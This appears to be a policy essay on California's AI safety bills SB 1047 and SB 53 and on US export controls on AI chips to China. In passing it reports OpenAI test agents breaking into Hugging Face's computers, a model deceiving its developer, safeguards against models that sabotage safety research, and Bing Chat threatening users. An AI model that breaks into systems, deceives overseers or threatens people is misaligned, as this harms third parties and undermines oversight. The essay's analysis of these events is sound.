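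People on both sides questioned their opponents' motives too. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that tests AI models. Critics pointed out that mandatory audits might bring the company customers. He gave up his stake and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight members of Congress from California, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. They wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties.

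Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether a company was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

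The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. Wiener could have answered either by amending the bill. The demand for evidence was harder to satisfy, because nobody had seen an AI model cause mass casualties and the bill was meant to prevent that from happening.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed that the NeurIPS conference should form a scientific consensus, published the article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* with sixteen co-authors in 2024. They argued that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting a "highly committal" policy. This is a reasonable demand, since legislatures are slow to repeal their mistakes. They proposed four milestones for researchers and policymakers: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to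 each danger, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for which policies would suit which circumstances.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that these milestones were too vague for anyone to know when they had been met. Their larger objection was that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will systematically neglect certain problems.

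One cause is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the mistake.

Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a language model insults an ethnic group, and train it to stop. It is much harder to detect the subtler prejudices that remain in the words and ideas the model associates with different people. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable the systems were.

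Evidence is also easier to find for harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings about the tenth. But a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine.

Biased evidence is a reason for a policymaker to be less confident in what she has heard so far, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence would be alarming. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes much the same case as Casper and colleagues, but mentions a cynical theory that AI executives may exaggerate the dangers to persuade regulators that only their companies can manage them. That would bias the evidence the other way.

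Casper and colleagues also raised the question of motive. Five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and another, Li, had co-founded the start-up World Labs. The group later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues then printed three unlabelled passages calling for more evidence and invited readers to guess who wrote them. The passages came from the Lofgren letter, a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

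The quiz proves less than it seems to. People who want to delay a necessary law and people who have good reason to doubt a bad one are about equally likely to ask for more evidence, so the request barely helps to tell them apart. The undisclosed affiliations are a better reason for suspicion, although someone with shares in an AI company may still be right about what the evidence supports.

### Do companies bring the evidence they ask for?

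*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies and others submit when regulators ask for their views. US federal agencies publish many of their proposed rules for anyone to comment on, and must consider the comments they receive. The researchers found 40 proposals and requests for information, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and led to an official response. These drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns.

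Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations, and checked its output against about a hundred comments that they had labelled by hand. They then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

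These results count against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues point out that the results are also awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy. A comment with few citations can still be informative, because a company may know things that nobody has published, but the regulator then has to trust the company.

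Tran and colleagues interpret the differences using two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow a policymaker's choices to the one the advocate favours, while an honest broker uses it to widen them. They class businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little, and civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every kind. This is the least convincing part of the study, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the conclusion it started with, and the researchers did not record what a comment argued for or how it used its sources. They acknowledge that their measures are indirect.

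Their figures on self-citation are more useful. Of the 779 organisations, 38 produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A regulator who wants to know whether a commenter is narrowing her choices would therefore learn more from checking who wrote the cited sources than from checking whether the commenter is a company.

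About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Regulators who want up-to-date evidence about AI often have to accept it before other scientists have checked it. The study cannot show whether any of the cited research influenced regulators, since many of the proposals have not become rules.

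### Rules that need less proof

Casper and colleagues want to lower the standard of proof for only some laws. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to require the label immediately, because the label is a small burden and informs people.

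They listed fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen and the United States fully met one.

The two groups of researchers agree more than the quiz about tobacco suggests. The 2024 article required strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and it also called for incident reporting and a registry, though it gave regulators no particular role in either. SB 1047 combined process rules, which required audits and incident reports, with a substantive rule that prohibited releasing dangerous models.

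A process rule can need less proof to justify it. Suppose, for example, that a disclosure rule costs companies $10 million a year, and that with better information a government could write a law worth $1 billion a year more than the one it would otherwise write. The disclosure rule is worth having if it raises the chance of getting the better law by more than one percentage point. But if the reports look the same whether or not there is a danger, they don't raise that chance at all, and even $10 million is too much. So a legislator can support a disclosure rule without being sure the danger is real, but she needs some reason to think the disclosures will be informative.

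This reasoning also answers part of Newsom's objection to size thresholds. A ban that mistakenly covers a harmless model may deprive the public of a useful product, while a disclosure rule that mistakenly covers one only creates unnecessary paperwork. But the rule will still miss dangerous small models, and the government won't receive any evidence about them.

### From the expert report to SB 53

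In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a report on how California should govern AI: Li; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Bommasani became one of the report's two lead writers. Anyone who shared the suspicions of Casper and colleagues could have expected the group to recommend more research and no law.

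Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill, but they argued that a government need not wait for harm before it acts. They also counted predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, that the state collect reports of harmful events, and that any thresholds be easy to change. They summed up the approach as "trust but verify", with companies applying their own expertise and independent parties checking their claims.

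Li had opposed SB 1047 and Bommasani had argued for a high standard of evidence, which makes their support for disclosure more persuasive. Their support isn't quite testimony against interest, though, because AI companies have much less to fear from disclosure than from lawsuits.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include many of the group's recommendations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one draft required annual outside audits, delayed until 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. The final law does not require audits. The committee also records that late amendments limited most incident reports to cases of actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of the models they use internally confidential. Much of what the legislature removed would have helped others verify the companies' claims.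 Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

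### What disclosure costs and what it can reveal

SB 53 is cheap for the companies it covers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers were mostly doing these things already. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

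Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment and for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept. The catastrophes that companies have to write about are as hypothetical as they were in SB 1047, although companies now only have to explain what they would do about them.

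SB 53 could also leave the state with more frameworks that contain less specific promises. The law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework but lets the company choose them, and the legislature set no standards for what a framework should contain. A company that faces a penalty for breaking a precise promise has a reason to replace it with a vague one.

The most revealing documents required by SB 53 may never become public. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explains that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so these summaries could give the state early warning. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that incident reports are exempt from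 California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Legislators could therefore learn more from SB 53 than researchers could, but they would have to interpret what they read without help from anyone outside government.

### What the law has produced so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its clearest result is a set of published frameworks, but Cal OES acknowledges in its reporting guide, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be almost as likely to publish one without the law. A first framework from a company that had always refused to publish one would be better evidence that the law had an effect.

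Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies and members of the public can report incidents through a confidential online portal. The state will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so outsiders have no official count until then.

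In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials concluded that this serious incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. As KQED explains, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law does cover one type of incident without actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But it exempts deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

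SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in if the state judged that the incident had made a disaster more likely, because that bill's definition included models acting on their own. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to update the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted companies to be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security. The request went against the company's usual interests, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure and had good reason to appear responsible.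 Newsom has since signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to have one.

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

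OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted the framework was ambiguous and said the new safety report had clarified it. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

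The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both documents, which suggests that disclosure helps outsiders find possible violations. But OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and ran the tests used to determine whether it applied. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a court might not penalise OpenAI even if it disagreed with the company's interpretation.

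Attorney General Rob Bonta took up the Hugging Face break-in as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he announced a subpoena for information at the end of September 2026. His statement said companies have a moral and legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. SB 53 may contribute little to what Bonta learns, since a prosecutor can investigate computer break-ins without a special AI law.

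Most of these results would look similar whether or not the law was working:

| What a policymaker sees | If the law is working | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish frameworks | Companies publish them and follow them | Companies publish them, as most did before |
| The state's first summary lists few incidents | There were few accidents, and companies reported them | Most accidents fell outside the definition, or companies kept quiet |
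| A watchdog alleges a breach and no penalty follows | Officials investigated and found no breach | Officials had no way to challenge the company's interpretation |
| A company rewrites its framework | It has improved its safeguards to match a new danger | It has dropped a promise it expected to break |

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors describe SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence that later laws can use. Two of the co-authors might be expected to favor the law, because Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the office that receives the incident reports. But the report also calls for California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

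The Office of Emergency Services could estimate how many incidents go unreported without waiting for a new law. It could list reportable incidents that came to light through victims, journalists or whistleblowers, and check how many of them the companies had already reported. The state's summary would probably be fairly complete if companies had reported eight out of ten, but if they had reported only two, there might be several times as many incidents as it showed. This method would make reporting look more complete than it is if outsiders mostly hear about incidents that are hard to hide, because companies are likely to report those anyway. It would also cover only incidents that the law defines as reportable, so the state would have to count cases like the Hugging Face break-in separately.

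## US export controls on AI chips

SB 53 costs AI companies very little, but export controls have cost Nvidia, the American designer of most of the leading AI chips, billions of dollars. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what Nvidia and its competitors can sell to China, and successive administrations have tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

Developers train and run AI models on thousands of these chips at a time. With more computing power they can train larger models and serve more people. Some supporters of the controls also see them as a safety measure. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and its allies argue that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing American development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

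Chips are physical goods, so the effects of a chip control should be easier for officials to see than those of a company's promise. But the people who sell, smuggle or rent out the chips know best where they end up.

### What the rules restricted, and why

The controls began with limits on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips used in military applications. Nvidia responded by designing two weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits.

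A year later the bureau closed this loophole. The 2022 rules had defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia had slowed that connection. As Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, the new rules ignored connection speed and added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size, so that buyers couldn't link many smaller chips instead. The rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted the chips delivered. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) suggests that the bureau's main concern was now to keep the United States ahead in AI.

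In January 2025, the departing Biden administration extended the licensing system to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that one purpose was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Congress's auditors found a year later that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress.

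In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked the H20, another chip that Nvidia had made for China, but it reversed the decision in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip", according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). In August, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

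Whether the controls worked therefore depends on which purpose a policymaker has in mind. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close links to the military bought two advanced Nvidia chips despite being on a US blacklist, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. If the purpose is to keep such chips from China's armed forces, the controls failed in this case. If it is to stay ahead in AI, two chips hardly matter. If the controls are a bargaining tool, giving them up for something better would be a success.

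### The attempt to sell China a better chip

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which it still could not sell to China. The US government would take 25% of the sales.

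The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now they would consider each application on its merits. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but it cannot find out who uses the chip after it arrives, so the government depends heavily on the Chinese buyer's own checks for that.

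Hardly any H200s reached China at first because China had its own restrictions. By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they reportedly held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

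Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China in November without publicly explaining why. About 600,000 of them were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

Relaxing the controls might have been a useful test of the argument, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that keeping American companies out of China would only help their Chinese rivals. But when Washington let Chinese companies buy the chips, Beijing kept most of them from doing so. A supporter of the controls can say this proves that China would have built its own chips anyway. Huang can say that the offer came too late, because after three years of controls China had learned not to rely on American suppliers. Both explanations fit what happened. Later evidence is also harder to interpret, because Beijing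 is now partly responsible for any chip shortage at Chinese AI companies.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could use American chips without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of AI chip importers as data centres there began, apparently legally, to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

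In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to those four countries and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

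The bureau maintains that these rental arrangements have been illegal since 2023. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. It had also backed a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over the practice. So a rental contract counted as lawful business in one year's figures could be counted as evasion in the next.

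Other members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In December 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), the bill would have required officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, for at least 30 months. Trump approved H200 sales within days of the bill's introduction.

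### Who thinks the controls worked?

Supporters say the controls delay China's progress in AI. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says they are responsible for much of China's growing disadvantage in chips. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and thinks the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic also supports strict controls. It competes with Chinese AI developers and needs chips itself, so it would have a commercial reason to want the controls even if it had no safety concerns.

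Opponents say the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Huang called them a "failure" in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to advance, as Capacity's *Nvidia CEO* reports. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and Republican senator John Kennedy said of Huang, "I don’t consider him to be an objective, credible source". But critics who don't sell chips have reached similar conclusions. *Export Controls Backfire*, published by the national security news site The Cipher Brief, argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to do more with less hardware. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that Beijing has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

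The Cipher Brief also concedes that the controls have "undoubtedly bought time". Both claims can be true, because a company that cannot buy a foreign chip may fall behind this year and work harder on a replacement for 2030. The disagreement is therefore over how much time the United States gains and what it can do with that time.

A third group thinks nobody has properly tried the policy. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, argues that Chinese companies were exploiting loopholes while the US government failed to enforce its existing controls. It says, for example, that Tencent put H20s into a data centre where a large model was trained, and very probably broke the rules by doing so. The US government acknowledged in its November 2026 rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access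 to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

This verdict suits people who favoured the controls from the start, since it makes every failure an argument for stricter ones. It may still be correct, but a government has to choose a policy it can enforce, and four years of loopholes give some reason to doubt that the next version will have fewer.

### What the usual evidence can show

Each camp cites much the same indicators to support its conclusion. Below, "working" means that the controls make China's AI progress slower than it would be without them.

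| Indicator | If the controls are working | If they are failing | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between US and Chinese models | It widens, or narrows less than it would have | It narrows as it would have anyway | Only if one knows how it would have changed |
| China's computing capacity | It grows more slowly than it would have | Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips fill the gap | Yes, but much of the capacity is hard to count |
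| Huawei's output | It stays small beside Nvidia's | It grows enough to replace Nvidia's | Yes, if one compares computing power and not numbers of chips |
| Nvidia's market share in China | It falls because Nvidia cannot sell | It falls because Chinese rivals take over | No |
| Smuggling estimates | They are low, or high because legal chips are scarce | They are high because the border leaks | Barely |
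| Prosecutions | They rise as officials catch smugglers, or fall as smugglers give up | They rise as smuggling grows, or stay low because nobody looks | No |

The gap between US and Chinese models attracts the most attention. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models. An opponent of the controls can take this parity as proof that chips matter less than Washington thought. A supporter can reply that Chinese developers trained those models on chips bought earlier, rented abroad or smuggled. The supporter can add that a country can build an excellent model without enough chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people. Better training methods, which the controls don't restrict, also help a developer catch up.

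Computing capacity is closer to what the controls are meant to change, but the available figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter ending in late October 2026. That would be $4,000 for each of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, far too little for such a chip. Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of them as sold, some may have come through intermediaries, or one of the figures may be wrong. A policymaker's estimate of how much computing power China had gained would differ greatly depending on which figure she used.

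The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia would make more and better chips. One side can therefore cite the fivefold rise in Huawei's chip production, while the other can cite its shrinking computing power relative to Nvidia's. The comparison with Nvidia is more relevant to an AI race, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls, since the United States had already worked to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China.

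Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, as TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'* reports. A policymaker can learn very little from this drop, because a rule against selling chips is supposed to reduce the seller's share. She would learn more from what the lost customers did. The controls achieved little if those customers bought Chinese chips that were just as good, but had some effect if they went without or used worse ones.

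Companies headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026, about 8% of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Kessler said that month that hardly any H200s had reached China, so most of this revenue presumably came from other products or from equipment that went elsewhere.

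### Smuggling

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Business Today reports an allegation that one Shanghai company, Litong, helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion into China. If this is correct, a single network supplied nearly a third as many chips as the ten approved companies could have bought legally under the limits reported in May 2026. But nobody can work out the national total from an allegation about one network. A 2025 Bloomberg investigation found plans for data centres in Xinjiang, China, that would have housed nearly 115,000 restricted chips. Nvidia replied that posting inquiries about chips online is not the same as building a working data centre.

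Even an accurate total of smuggled chips would be ambiguous. Heavy smuggling suggests that chips are getting past the controls, but also that the controls have made them scarce, since buyers have little reason to pay smugglers for a chip they can buy legally or replace with a Chinese one. Prices would help separate the two. If the same chip costs far more in Shenzhen than in California in the same month, the controls are making it scarce. A small difference would suggest either that chips get through easily or that buyers have good alternatives.

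Enforcement depends heavily on when officials decide to act. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024. Nvidia put it on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, but the government did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). By then, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had resigned after admitting to an affair, amid reports that he was close to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of passing information to Beijing. Nvidia's board had just reinstated him. China denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

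Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. Anyone who used the blacklist to measure smuggling would have seen no problem at Megaspeed in 2025 and a serious one in late 2026, although the conduct under investigation had begun much earlier.

Random inspections would give a more dependable signal. If one exported chip in twenty had gone missing, inspectors who tried to locate a hundred chips chosen at random from the sales records would find at least one missing more than 99% of the time. They could repeat this each year and compare the results, which they can't sensibly do with prosecutions. Inspections would be expensive, need cooperation from foreign data centres, and miss chips that never appeared in the records.

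### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming. News reports put its training cost at less than $6 million, while American companies were planning to spend billions on data centres. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day.

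The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an earlier model on which it built R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours in total. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which brought the total to $5.576 million.

The report said plainly that the published figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff and the price of the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. It also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1, though DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000. DeepSeek had been honest enough about the figure's narrow scope, but many people compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies.

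Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, and the United States allowed its sale to China until the October 2023 rules. R1 therefore shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the early controls allowed, but it is much weaker evidence about the later rules. Some American critics suspected that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted, including smuggled ones, and if it did, it would have good reason not to say so.

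All three camps said R1 confirmed their view. Critics of the controls saw a company that had learned to work around a shortage of good chips, as they had warned. People who blamed weak enforcement pointed to the H800 loophole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that month that R1 made strict controls more important. He argued that falling costs were normal in AI and that companies would spend the savings on training better models, so whoever had the most chips would keep the advantage.

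DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Supporters of the controls like to quote this, and it is fairly good evidence that the controls were causing some difficulty. Liang had a reason to complain, since he would benefit if the United States relaxed the controls, but one might also have expected a patriotic founder to say that American restrictions made no difference.

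None of the three camps had to change its view after R1, because R1 was consistent with all three theories. To choose between them, a policymaker would need to know what the same engineers would have built with unlimited access to the best chips. If they would have used the same efficient methods on a much larger cluster, the controls held DeepSeek back. If they found those methods only because they were short of chips, the controls may have helped both DeepSeek and American companies, which could read about the methods in DeepSeek's papers.

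### Sellers, smugglers and governments

Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list five months earlier. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him about this under oath in December 2026, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He also told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

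Even if the 2025 statement was sincere, its value depends on how hard Nvidia had looked. A company that barely checks its customers will find no smuggling, whether or not there is any. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman who had questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, told reporters that the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker. Nvidia now requires customers to use software that tracks its chips, which could produce much better information, provided someone other than Nvidia can check it.

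Smugglers distort the evidence by hiding. Investigators know about the networks that made mistakes, attracted a journalist's attention or became too large to overlook, and the rest may be quite different.

Governments also have reasons to slant their accounts. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* claimed that the bureau's earlier controls had hindered China's ability to produce advanced chips and AI. The bureau may have been right, but it was judging its own rules. In July 2026, Kessler said that few H200s had reached China, which was reassuring to anyone worried about the sales he had approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed his staff to speed up those approvals.

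*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chinese government's published plan for a national network that pools computing power, with a target of over 300 exaflops by 2025. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target is useful for judging China's ambition, but it doesn't show how many working chips the country has. Beijing can gain from exaggerating its computing power when it wants to convince Washington that the controls are pointless, and from understating it when it wants to avoid new ones.

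### What would China have without the controls?

Rhodium Group estimates how much difference the choice of policy could still make. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, and projects the ratio to 2030 under two policies. In one, Trump strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. In the other, the United States stops H200 sales and cracks down on smuggling and remote access. Rhodium projects each policy's effect with both slow and fast growth in China's own chip production.

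| US computing power as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

These are projections, not measurements of what the controls have done since 2022. To measure their effect, someone would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought from Nvidia and how much China would have invested in its own chip industry without the controls. Both are uncertain, since Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls.

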